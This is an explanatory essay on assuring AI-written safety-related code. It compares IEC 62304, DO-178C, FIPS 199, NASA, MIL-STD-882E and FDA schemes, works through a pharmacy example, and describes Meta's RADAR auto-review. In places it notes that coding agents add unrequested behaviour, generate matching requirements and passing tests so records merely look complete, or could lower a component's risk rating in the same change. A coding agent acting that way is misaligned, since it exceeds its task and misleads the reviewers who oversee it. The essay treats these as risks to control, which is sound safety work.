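The medical device software standard IEC 62304 has a category that seems to fit AI-written code, called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). A component is SOUP if it already exists, is generally available and was not made for the medical device, or if someone developed it earlier without keeping adequate records of the process. A typical example is an open-source database used for an infusion pump's usage log.

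Code that an agent writes for the pump's dose control is usually not SOUP under this definition, because the agent wrote it for the device and the manufacturer can record the requirement, the review and the tests. Its provenance is unknown in the everyday sense, since nobody can say which training examples shaped it, but the definition depends on the software's purpose and development records. The code is the manufacturer's own software, and all the requirements of its safety class apply.

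Treating an agent's code as SOUP would also give manufacturers an incentive to let agents write the most dangerous code, because they could then avoid much of the work of class C. For a SOUP component in class B or C, manufacturers specify the functions and performance they need and the hardware and software it runs on. If its failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, they also review the supplier's published list of known faults. They generally do not write a detailed design for it or verify its units. An agent's code would have no supplier's list of faults to review.

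If the agent adds a public library, the library is SOUP, and the manufacturer has to identify it and its version. A developer who skims the change might not notice the library. If an agent wrote a prototype two years ago and nobody kept records, the prototype arguably fits the second part of the definition. But under the 2015 amendment, a manufacturer cannot claim that a whole medical device software system is SOUP.

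IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the five TQLs. For classes B and C, it requires manufacturers to control the versions of tools that could affect the software, which would include a coding agent. ISO 13485 also requires them to validate the software they use in their quality management system, in proportion to the risk. Neither the FDA nor the EU's notified bodies, the organisations that assess many devices before sale, appears to have ruled publicly on whether model-written code is SOUP. Until one does, the safer interpretation is that the code is the manufacturer's own, which requires no special argument at an audit.

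### Is it enough to check the output?

Some engineers see little need to qualify a model if they verify its output. Tan argues that an automatic checker can decide whether an output has a stated property, no matter how it was produced. If a tool proves that the horn's code can never divide by zero, the proof holds whether a novice, an expert or a model wrote the division. Aviation already accepts this reasoning for compilers.

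Tan tried this approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, dividing the work into 17 units. A model wrote the program that defined the part's geometry. The program had to pass 23 automatic checks before it could be used in the analysis, and it passed them at the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the procedure referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. This was one case, run by the paper's author and outside software development, but it shows that a team can decide in advance what happens when there is too little evidence.

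The argument is weaker when the checks are incomplete, as they usually are. A checker can only test the property it is given, and that property may not match what the requirement meant. Human review also has problems. Tan cites research in which both novices and experts became complacent about automated systems, and a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully.

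The number of faults left after verification depends partly on how many the code had to begin with. Suppose reviews and tests catch 90% of faults. Code that starts with 100 faults ends with ten, and code that starts with 200 ends with 20, even though both projects did the same checks and met the same objectives. German's analysts found anomalies in finished military code at levels A and B, so verification does let faults through. Verifying a model's output is enough to comply with DO-178C, but the software would be less safe than before if models make more mistakes than the people they replace, or mistakes that are harder to catch. If models make fewer mistakes, the same checks would leave the software safer.

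### Studies of models on safety-related code

Compliance with a coding standard is the simplest thing to measure. MISRA, which began in the British motor industry, publishes rules for C and C++ that ban confusing or unpredictable constructs. DO-178C requires code at levels A to C to conform to the project's coding standard, and many projects base theirs on MISRA. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) compared how well C++ code from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 and Microsoft Copilot followed the MISRA rules.

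Comparisons like this go out of date quickly, and better models are only one reason. Many MISRA rules can be checked automatically, so a coding agent can run the checker and correct the code until the checker finds no more violations. The number of violations in a model's first answer is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will submit.

Following the rules is also weak evidence that the code does the right thing. The horn program that ignores the aircraft's height could satisfy every rule in MISRA. An agent that clears all the warnings may even make such a fault harder to spot, because tidy code looks trustworthy.

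Functional correctness is harder to check. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) used models to write the checks instead of the code. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 a requirement in plain English with the corresponding C code. Their examples included a monitor that stops errors spreading in a system with three redundant signals, and flight software that integrates a signal over time. The models turned each requirement into a more precise statement and then into assertions, lines in the program that state what must be true at that point. A separate tool, ESBMC, then checked whether the code could violate them.

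This division of work is sensible because the model does the tedious translation and ESBMC's result does not depend on the model's assessment of the code. An engineer can also read a one-line assertion faster than the function it describes. But the model has the code as input when it writes the assertion and could therefore copy a mistake from it, as it might when writing a test. ESBMC would then find no violation, so someone still has to compare the assertion with the requirement.

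The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run locally, but it failed at every task. In 2025, a team that wanted to run a frozen model on its own computers might therefore have had to accept a much weaker one.

All the models in these two studies are at least a year old. Newer ones are much better at programming and probably make fewer errors in syntax and logic. It is less clear how much better they are at noticing that a requirement is ambiguous. That matters more for safety, because a more capable model that misreads a requirement will implement the wrong interpretation with fewer coding errors. The most useful new study would compare current agents with experienced engineers on the same requirements and count the faults that remain after the checks required at each software level.

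### Code without requirements, and requirements written afterwards

A coding agent often does more than it was asked to do. If told to fix the horn's test button, it might also make the program ignore a sensor that changes too quickly, or reuse the last height reading if a new one is late. Either addition may be sensible, but reusing an old reading could keep the horn silent during a landing. The team must delete the added code or report its behavior to the safety engineers as a derived requirement.

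Agents make it easy to follow this rule in form only. An agent that adds code can also write the derived requirement, link the two and generate a passing test within a minute. The records will look complete even though nobody decided that the aircraft needed the behavior. The safety engineers may also receive so many derived requirements that they stop reading them closely.

Writing requirements from existing code can be legitimate, and Charrier lists it among the valuable uses of AI. Many companies have old software that works but is poorly documented. A model that drafts the missing requirements could save months of work, as long as engineers check the drafts against what the system is supposed to do.

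A requirement written from the code can describe the code's faults as intended behavior. Given the horn program without a height condition, a model might write, "The horn shall sound when the gear is up or the test button is pressed." The code meets this requirement and will pass tests based on it, so a reviewer who follows the links between the requirement, the code and the tests will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to compare the requirement with the system requirement above it, which mentions 500 feet.

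The order of the work therefore matters as well as the links. Configuration records show when each item changed, so a reviewer can see whether a requirement existed before the code. If an agent submits a requirement and its code in the same change, a person should approve the requirement first, without looking at the code. If the team has no written system requirement to compare that requirement with, the approver must know what the users need.

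The defence department's instruction also requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, and to include this record in the software's evidence. If a team later discovers that one version often confused feet with metres, it can use the record to find all the code that version generated and check it again, though the record does not prove that the code is correct.

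## Rating components when no hazard analysis exists

Avionics developers who add a derived requirement can report it to safety engineers, who have a list of the ways each function could fail and the effects of each failure. An online pharmacy probably has no such list and nobody whose job is to write one. Its developers may still want to check some components more strictly than others, especially if coding agents write most of the changes.

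Suppose the pharmacy's website has four components. A payment service charges customers' cards. A dosage checker compares each prescription with the patient's age, weight and other medicines, and warns the pharmacist if the dose looks dangerous. A recommendation widget suggests other products, and an internal log viewer lets staff search the website's activity records. A real dosage checker may count as a medical device, and its manufacturer would then probably follow IEC 62304, but this example assumes the checker is not one.

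### What a team loses without the analysis

Without a list of failure conditions, developers tend to rate a component by how important it sounds or how hard it was to write. "Payment" sounds more important than "recommendation", but you can't tell from either name what a failure would do to a customer.

An aircraft function also has a fixed use, such as showing airspeed to a pilot, so engineers can predict the effects of its failure. But a date library written for a calendar app may later be used to calculate when a patient's tablets run out. Its developers cannot rate the severity of a failure in that use because they do not know about it.

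In most companies, the developer who wants to release a component also decides how much checking it gets, whereas in aviation the safety process sets the level.

Better controls on agents still depend on risk ratings. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules for when an agent's work may be merged, released or manufactured. The rules require more independent evidence for riskier work, so somebody has to supply the risk level. Koch requires that it come from a source that the agent's proposed change cannot alter. A team with component ratings should protect its ratings in the same way, or an agent could lower a component's rating in the same change that makes it more dangerous.

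### Rating the information a system holds

US federal agencies rate most of their computer systems by the information in them. The rules are in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST suggests that private companies consider using the rules too.

For each type of information, officials consider three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost if someone sees the information without permission, integrity if someone changes or destroys it without permission, and availability if people can't get it when they need it. Officials rate the potential impact of each loss:

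- **Low** means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss.
- **Moderate** means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or an injury that does not threaten life.
- **High** means severe or catastrophic harm, including death.

NIST counts loss of privacy as harm to individuals. For each of the three losses, a system takes the highest rating of any information in it, which NIST calls the high water mark. Officials who need a single rating for the system use the highest of the three.

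In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine office data. The readings are not secret, but wrong or missing ones could be disastrous, so under the rule the system starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then use their judgement to raise confidentiality to moderate, because an outsider could misuse knowledge of how the system works.

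The pharmacy's dosage checker relies on a table of maximum doses. Someone who tampered with the table could kill a patient, so the checker is rated high. The payment service is probably moderate, because stolen card numbers or false charges could cost customers a lot of money. The recommendation widget and the log viewer are also moderate if they hold customers' names alongside their medicines, since a leak could reveal who has HIV. If the pharmacy treats all four components as one system, that system is rated high.

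A weakness of FIPS 199 is that it rates a system's information but not its programs. NIST acknowledges that programs need protection too, but assumes for simplicity that the information's ratings adequately reflect the worst case. That assumption works for the table of doses but less well for a program that tells a dispensing robot which drawer to open, because the program stores almost nothing and a team listing the system's information might overlook it.

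FIPS 199 also defines integrity narrowly. If a developer with permission to edit the dosage checker merges a wrong formula, the change is authorized, so on a literal reading there is no loss of integrity. The law that NIST quotes uses the broader word "improper", but the rating is still meant for choosing security measures, such as limits on who can edit the table, and these would not find the wrong formula. A team that borrows FIPS 199 for code review has to decide for itself what testing a high rating requires.

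### Rating the mission that software serves

NASA (2022) sorts software by its use, in a set of engineering requirements called NPR 7150.2D. As in DO-178C, the strictest category is A.

| Class | Typical software |
|---|---|
| A | Software needed to fly people in space |
| B | Software needed to fly uncrewed spacecraft or very large aircraft projects |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft and major research facilities |
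| D | Engineering tools and basic research |
| E | Experiments with design ideas that no operation relies on |
| F | Business and IT systems, such as payroll and public websites |

If several NASA software classes could apply to a program, the project manager chooses the highest. NASA applies fewer requirements, with less rigor, to the lower classes. A manager can usually classify a program in minutes without knowing how it might fail. For example, the software in a music player that an astronaut takes into space is not class A, because the mission does not need it. The classes also depend on how complex the software is and how much NASA has invested, as well as on severity.

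All four of the pharmacy's components are class F, so the classes don't help its developers divide their effort. NASA warns that a defect in class F software may affect safety, but it doesn't require class F developers to link their requirements to hazards, though it does require this for classes A to D.

NASA makes up for this with a separate decision about whether each component is safety-critical. If it is, developers must achieve full MC/DC, and no single software event may trigger an identified hazard. The dosage checker would presumably qualify and the log viewer would not, even if both had the same class. But developers need some knowledge of the hazards to make this decision.

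NASA's rule on prototypes would be useful in any company. Class E software can be a low-effort experiment, but once a programme decides to use it in operation, the team has to reclassify it for that use. A coding agent can turn a prototype into a working product in an afternoon, so a team could easily forget to rate it again.

### Rating severity and control

*MIL-STD-882E*, a US Department of Defense safety standard for military systems, rates software by combining the severity of an accident with how much control the software has. The department uses control because historical data cannot show how likely a software function is to fail. The definitions here come from the 2012 text, which the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) has since amended.

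The standard has four severity categories. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cause a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cause a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible.

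Engineers then place the software in one of five control categories:

1. It acts on its own, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident.
2. It acts or gives urgent information, but a person or an independent safeguard has time to step in.
3. Several independent safeguards would also have to fail.
4. It gives people safety information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
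5. It plays no part in safety.

The two ratings together give a criticality index, from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

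The pharmacy's dosage checker could contribute to a death, so its severity is catastrophic. If a robot packs every order that the checker passes, the checker is in control category 1 and has an index of 1. The index is still 1 if a pharmacist reviews the orders but relies on the checker's warnings. It becomes 2, a less critical rating, if there are several independent safeguards, such as a second pharmacist who calculates the dose separately and a dispensing machine that blocks large quantities.

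The weakness of the software method is that engineers have to know the hazard before they can start. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, give an identified hazard as the first step. The recommendation widget could suggest ibuprofen to a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin, and the combination can cause fatal bleeding. A team that hadn't thought of this would probably give the widget an index of 5, but with this hazard identified the index is 3 or stricter.

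The Department of Defense has a good rule for skipped work. If engineers do not complete the tasks for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or formally accept the risk. A pharmacy that followed this rule when releasing an unreviewed dosage checker would at least know who had accepted the risk.

### A single question about safety

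The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) gives a shorter rule for software that manufacturers use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, rather than for software inside the devices. The agency replaced that document five months later with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026).

Manufacturers ask whether a software failure could cause a quality problem that would foreseeably compromise safety. If so, the software has "high process risk". They can rate each function separately instead of the whole program, and should put in no more effort than the risk requires. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, the amount of documentation should also match the risk.

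The question takes little time, but the answer depends on what the manufacturer can foresee. Makers of medical devices should already have done a risk analysis under ISO 14971, so they can look up whether a badly sealed package could infect a patient. The pharmacy's developers have no such analysis and would have to rely on intuition.

The right rating can also change while the software stays the same. Kneat, which sells validation software, classes programs that alert staff to exceptions as not high risk. This is reasonable as long as staff also check the process themselves. If they come to rely on the alerts and stop checking, faulty products could get through when the program fails to send one.

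### Rating uptime and revenue

Many software companies already sort their services into tiers, usually by how much an outage would cost. A top-tier service might have engineers on call at night and a target of working 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. A lower tier's 99% target allows more than three and a half days.

The pharmacy would probably put payments in the top tier and the log viewer in the bottom tier. It might rank the recommendation widget above the dosage checker, because the widget brings in sales and a pharmacist can look up doses by hand while the checker is down.

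These tiers make sense for deciding whom to page at night, but they are a poor guide to how carefully to review code because they measure the harm from a service that stops and ignore the harm from one that gives wrong answers. A dosage checker could have perfect uptime while approving every prescription, including dangerous ones. Wrong answers can also do more harm than an outage, which is why aviation engineers rate a believable wrong altitude as worse than a blank display.

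### Where the ratings disagree

The table shows plausible ratings for the pharmacy under the three government schemes, if each component counts as a separate system.

| Component | FIPS 199 | NASA | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Moderate | F | 4 or 5, but 3 or stricter if a failure could delay vital medicine |
| Dosage checker | High | F, and safety-critical | 1 or 2 |
| Recommendation widget | Moderate | F | 5, or 3 or stricter if it could suggest a dangerous medicine |
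| Log viewer | Moderate | F | 5 |

All three methods single out the dosage checker, although NASA's does so only through the separate decision about safety. Their ratings differ most for the log viewer. FIPS 199 gives it the same rating as the payment service because a leak would reveal customers' medicines. MIL-STD-882E requires no safety work on it because reading a log cannot injure anyone.

The payment service is hard to rate because its worst failure might not involve money. Under MIL-STD-882E, a wrong charge is at most a small loss of property. But if the website won't send insulin until a payment goes through, a fault that declines valid cards could leave a diabetic patient without it. Someone who considers only the information the service holds or the cost of a wrong charge would probably miss this.

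A team could take the highest rating for each component, but this would not catch a hazard that nobody had considered. The team would learn more by looking at why the ratings differ. For example, the log viewer's two ratings suggest that it needs careful review of who can see what and little testing of anything else.

### Harms that component ratings miss

**Privacy.** The aviation and military schemes concern accidents, so they mostly leave out privacy. The Department of Defense counts fines in the cost of an accident, but its definition of an accident doesn't cover leaked medical records. FIPS 199 does cover such leaks, but a team using it can still miss harms from combining information in two components. For example, if one log holds only delivery addresses and times, and another holds only which medicines left the warehouse and when, anyone who can search both could work out who ordered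 what.

**Slow data corruption.** Suppose a program imports patients' weights from clinics every night and gets one record in 10,000 wrong. With 200,000 patients, that is 20 wrong weights a night, and about 1,800 after 90 nights if the errors affect different patients. The dosage checker then uses the wrong weights, even though its own code is correct. If the pharmacy keeps backups for 30 days, even the oldest one contains about 1,200 errors. Undoing the change that caused the errors prevents new ones but does not repair the old ones.

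A rating based on one night's errors would be too low, because the damage depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. Teams should estimate both the severity and the time to discovery, and review programs that write permanent data more strictly than programs that only display it.

People may use a component in ways its authors never learn of. Customer service staff, for example, might start using the log viewer to tell patients whether their medicine has shipped. A wrong answer could then leave a patient waiting for insulin that is not coming, even though nobody has changed the log viewer's code. Coding agents may make such uses more common, since an agent that needs a search function can reuse the log viewer's without telling its authors.

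MIL-STD-882E says engineers should reconsider the control category of old software when it becomes part of a larger group of systems. NASA requires projects that reuse a component to verify it for its intended use as thoroughly as they would a similar new one. Both rules sensibly give the work to the people who know about the new use, since the original developers may not know about it. Inside one company, developers can check which other programs call their component, but a public library's developers usually cannot.

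### A hazard analysis in one day

A small team can do a useful analysis in a day by simplifying the method aviation engineers use. At the pharmacy, the team should include a developer, a pharmacist and someone who answers customer complaints, because developers are unlikely to know how patients use the website.

1. **List what the system does for people.** The team writes "warns about dangerous doses" instead of "dosage checker", because one function may involve several components. It also collects past incidents and complaints.
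2. **Ask how each function could fail.** A guide to reliable software from the Department of Defense (2023) provides some prompts. The function might not run when it should, run at the wrong time, work only partly, or fail to detect and recover from a fault. The team should add two questions, about wrong results that look right and about information reaching the wrong person.
3. **Rate the worst believable effect on people.** The team assumes that the software does fail, as manufacturers do under IEC 62304. It might use high for death or serious injury, medium for a large financial loss or leaked medical records, and low for anything less.
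4. **Ask what would stop the harm, and how soon someone would notice.** The team lowers a rating by one step only if the safeguard is independent of the software. A pharmacist who relies on the checker's warnings does not count.
5. **Give each component the highest rating of any function it supports.** Shared code and shared data take the highest rating of anything that depends on them.
6. **Record the ratings, the reasons and an owner.** The owner reviews them after an incident or when someone finds a new use for a component, and keeps them where coding agents can't edit them.

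With 12 functions and six questions for each, there are 72 questions. At three minutes each, they take about three and a half hours, which leaves the afternoon for the ratings. The pharmacy's results might include these:

| Function | Failure | Worst believable effect | What would stop it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about dangerous doses | Misses an overdose for a child | Death | Nothing independent | High |
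| Take payment | Declines a valid card for an insulin order | Death | The customer sees the refusal and can phone or go elsewhere | Medium |
| Suggest products | Offers ibuprofen to someone on warfarin | Fatal bleeding | Nothing | High |
| Search the logs | Shows prescriptions to all staff | Loss of privacy | Nothing | Medium |

The recommendation widget looked trivial but turned out to be as dangerous as the dosage checker. The pharmacy could review it strictly, but it would take less work to stop it from suggesting medicines and then rate it low. Under the Department of Defense's standard, engineers should likewise remove a hazard through design if they can, and warnings, procedures and training rank as the least effective measures. Simple changes like this may be a more valuable result of the day than the ratings.

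Once the team has written its own list, a language model could suggest further failures. It may invent some, as the models that Yu and colleagues tested did, but an invented hazard takes a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed one could hurt someone. It makes sense, then, to let the model add hazards but not remove them. The team can test a model by describing the system as it was before some past incidents and counting how many of them the model predicts. Incidents that never became public are best, because they can't be in the model's training data.

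A one-day analysis does not replace a full one. It covers failures one at a time, so it misses combinations and common causes, and it provides no evidence that a safeguard works or that components are properly separated. The people doing it may also share the developers' assumptions. Boeing had far more time and expertise when it assessed MCAS, but its assumptions about pilots were still wrong.

The pharmacy should therefore have specialists analyse the dosage checker fully before anyone relies on it, and ask a lawyer whether it counts as a medical device. The log viewer probably needs no more than the day's work, unless customer service staff use it to tell patients where their insulin is.

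## Rating a single change

The pharmacy's ratings apply to components, but a coding agent submits edits. A one-line edit to the dosage checker might correct the spelling of a warning or switch the warning off, so neither the component's rating nor the edit's size determines how much checking the edit needs. Aviation and medicine also rate software rather than changes to it. Engineers in both fields therefore assess a proposed change with a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and which earlier checks no longer hold.

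### Change impact analysis in aviation

Suppose a manufacturer wants the landing gear horn to sound below 600 feet instead of 500. The software stays at level C, so the checks must be as strict as before, but the change impact analysis determines how many of them the developers have to repeat.

The FAA expects developers to do the verification the analysis shows is needed, and to summarise the analysis in the project's certification documents. For the horn, they would review the new requirement and the edited line, then run tests on both sides of 600 feet. An old test that expects silence at 550 feet would now fail, and someone would have to correct its expected result using the new requirement, not the program's output.

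DO-178C lets developers choose how to find the affected area. They can check where data goes, which components call which, how the timing changes, or which requirements link to the edited code. If a cockpit display uses the horn's threshold to determine when to show a gear warning, tracing the data would show that the edit affects the display too, although nobody touched its code.

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which is advice rather than formal guidance, has a checklist for change impact analysis. The checklist covers changes to the requirements, code, software level, tools, processor, configuration data and interfaces. It also covers items that a change affects but that developers did not modify. A new compiler version therefore needs an analysis even if the source code stays the same. Similarly, when a team replaces its AI reviewer with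 a newer model, its earlier measurements of the reviewer may no longer apply.

The analysis can also show that very little needs repeating. If a programmer corrects a comment in level A code and the compiler produces exactly the same program as before, the old test results still apply. The code remains level A, and the next edit is treated as a change to level A code.

The FAA wants developers to review the service record of older approved software before modifying it. They must plan how to resolve any problem that could affect safety in the new installation, and must first correct known faults in the process that produced the software. Few ordinary teams check for such problems before they let an agent build on an old component.

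### Changes to medical device software

The maintenance clauses of IEC 62304 require manufacturers to analyse how a requested change would affect the released product and the systems connected to it. Under Clause 7.4, they must then determine whether the change could add a new cause of a hazardous situation and whether it needs new safeguards. For class B and C software, manufacturers must also check whether the change interferes with existing safeguards. They repeat any earlier work that the change has made invalid, including the classification.

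The last point matters for the infusion pump's usage log, which is class A because it cannot disturb dose control. Suppose a developer edits the log so that it requests the operating hours from dose control every second, instead of receiving a copy. A fault in the log could now send dose control too many requests and delay a dose. The edit is in class A code, but it removes the reason for that rating, so the log becomes class C unless the developer restores the separation.

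The FDA has to decide a further question, which is when a change is important enough for the agency to look at the device again. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* takes manufacturers through a series of questions. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the device back to its cleared specification, usually needs no more than a note in the manufacturer's files. A new submission is likely to be necessary if the change:

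- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control;
- creates or alters a safeguard against significant harm;
- could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job.

The first two questions depend mainly on how bad the harm could be, and none of the questions concerns the number of lines changed. A one-character edit to a dose limit could therefore require a submission, while a complete redesign of the menu colours might not.

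Manufacturers compare a changed device with the version the FDA last cleared rather than with the previous release. Otherwise a company could make 50 small changes, each harmless compared with the version before it, and end up with a very different device that nobody outside the company had examined. Coding agents can make 50 small changes in a day. If a team reviews each edit only against the previous version, its code could drift in the same way, so the team might occasionally compare a critical component with the last version that a person read in full.

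### What a change can reach

The reach of a change, which software engineers often call its blast radius, is the edited component and every component that depends on it, directly or through others. One component depends on another if a fault in the second could make the first go wrong. A team can give the change the most severe rating of any component in its reach.

Suppose the pharmacy has these five components:

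- A number parser turns text such as "2.5" into a number.
- The payment service uses the parser to read prices.
- A weight importer uses the parser to read patients' weights from clinics.
- The dosage checker uses the weights that the importer has stored.
- The recommendation widget picks from a fixed list that contains no medicines, and uses none of the others.

The team rated the dosage checker high, the payment service medium and the widget low. The parser and the importer cannot hurt anyone by themselves. The table shows the rating for an edit to each component.

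| Edited component | Components within reach | Rating of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Number parser | Parser, payment service, weight importer, dosage checker | High |
| Payment service | Payment service | Medium |
| Weight importer | Weight importer, dosage checker | High |
| Dosage checker | Dosage checker | High |
| Recommendation widget | Recommendation widget | Low |

A customer who orders a mobility scooter for 1,200 pounds pays 1.20 pounds because the parser treats the comma as a decimal point. A coding agent fixes this with one line that deletes commas before the parser reads the number. Prices are then correct, and all the payment tests pass.

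But some clinics write decimals with a comma. The parser used to read a baby's weight of "7,5" kilograms as 7.5 and now reads it as 75. If the maximum dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the dosage checker's limit for this baby rises from 112.5 milligrams to 1,125. The change was submitted as a payment fix, and a reviewer going by that description would have rated it medium.

A tool that lists every program calling the parser would find the payment service and the importer. It would miss the dosage checker, which reads the database that the importer fills but never calls the importer. The team would then rate the edit medium, because the importer is harmless on its own. To find the worst effect, someone has to trace the data as well as the calls, as DO-178C suggests.

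No team will find every dependency. Koch proposes that, for higher-risk work, a team should re-check more when it doesn't know everything a piece of evidence depends on, and never treat a gap in its list of dependencies as proof that nothing else changed. He has not tested this rule in production. It seems sensible for anything that writes to shared data, because it is hard to list every program that reads that data.

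Rating changes by reach can put too many of them in the "high" category. If every component uses one logging library, every edit to that library gets the highest rating in the company, and reviewers may start to skim "high" changes. Impact analysis helps here too, because it can narrow what the checks cover, while the rating determines how strict they are. The pharmacy could run the old and new parsers on last night's 200,000 weights and list the differences, so that a person would only have to read those. The comparison would miss the fault, though, if no clinic had sent a comma that night.

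The team could also make the edit somewhere else. If the payment service removes the commas before it passes a price to the parser, the edit can affect only the payment service, so it is rated medium. Barriers between components limit the reach of a change in the same way. Telling agents to put each fix in the component that needs it, and to leave shared code alone unless there is a reason to change it, would take almost no effort.

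### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people were slightly hurt, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records.

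Suspicion fell on the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the alert that Airbus sent to airlines on 28 November, which described a vulnerability to solar flares in computers running software version L104. That day, EASA ordered airlines to return affected aircraft to the earlier version, L103+, before their next flight. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

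EASA has since stated that a software update introduced the susceptibility, but whether it caused the drop is less certain. In July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which allows other approved versions besides L103+ and calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

A software update could make an aircraft sensitive to radiation because software provides some of the protection against it. A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Several computers do the same calculation and outvote the one that goes wrong, and the software can also protect important values. On the A380's landing gear system, which Daniels helped develop, the program kept three copies of each critical value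 and restored a damaged copy from the other two.

Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect its data well enough. He says this is a guess, because Airbus has not published the details. If he is right, the new function might have passed every test on the ground and still left the aircraft less protected than before. A change impact analysis would have to identify the protections the old version relied on and check whether the new code has them too. An ordinary edit can just as easily leave out a protection, for example by adding a second way to place an order that skips the dosage checker.

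The regulators rated the problem by its worst possible effect, not by the 100 feet that the aircraft lost. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits and lead to "loss of continued safe flight and landing". This matches the definition of a catastrophic failure condition, so the software was presumably level A, which requires the strictest checks. Those checks did not keep the vulnerability out, and there is no public evidence on whether the impact analysis missed it or the analysts judged it acceptable.

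Undoing the change was fairly easy. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the fix, at three hours of labour each, for a total of about $140,000, excluding parts. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the software fix essentially reversed the recent update, although some older aircraft appear to have needed new hardware. A quick reversal is possible only if someone has kept the previous version, as DO-178C's configuration management rules require, and knows which version each aircraft has.

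### How Meta's RADAR handles a change

Meta rates individual changes directly, at a scale that aviation never faces. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and significant lines per change by 106%, which together would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some changes without waiting for a person.

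A change passes through several stages, and if it fails at any of them, it goes to a human reviewer:

1. RADAR sorts the change by who or what wrote it.
2. Fixed rules exclude certain kinds of code and certain authors.
3. A machine-learned model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as removing dead code, or risky ones, such as a possible security hole. It has to be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and a single risk signal disqualifies the change.
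5. Automated builds and tests run. Changes by bots then wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still reject them.

The score is a percentile, so a threshold of 20 means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify. Adams and colleagues give different default thresholds for different sources.

| Source of the change | Share that can qualify on the risk score | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
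| Conventional program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere | No score needed | People approve the program once |
| AI agent following an approved set of instructions | Safest 50% | No incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days, and a daily limit |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | Approved source |
| Person | Safest 5% | Suitable role, and a place on an on-call rota |

Each part of the company can change these settings, and one has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the score hardly restricts them.

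People face the strictest threshold, probably because a person's next change could be of any kind. An approved agent does one narrow job, such as deleting unused code, thousands of times and builds up a record that Meta can check.

Changes written by people can get two kinds of approval. The first lets the author merge the change immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. The second has stricter criteria and requires no human review.

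### Severity in the exclusions

The Diff Risk Score predicts whether a change will lead to a bad outcome, mainly a production incident, which is a failure serious enough for Meta to record and investigate. It does not predict how severe the incident would be. An outage of the staff canteen's menu and a leak of private messages could each count as one incident if Meta recorded both.

RADAR deals with severity mostly through its exclusions. It does not approve changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports, however low their score. It also excludes open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, and changes that touch listed files or contain listed phrases. Agents whose instructions have caused incidents or target sensitive areas can be permanently blocked. Agents with "test" in their name are also permanently blocked,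 because Meta does not want agents altering its test systems without human oversight.

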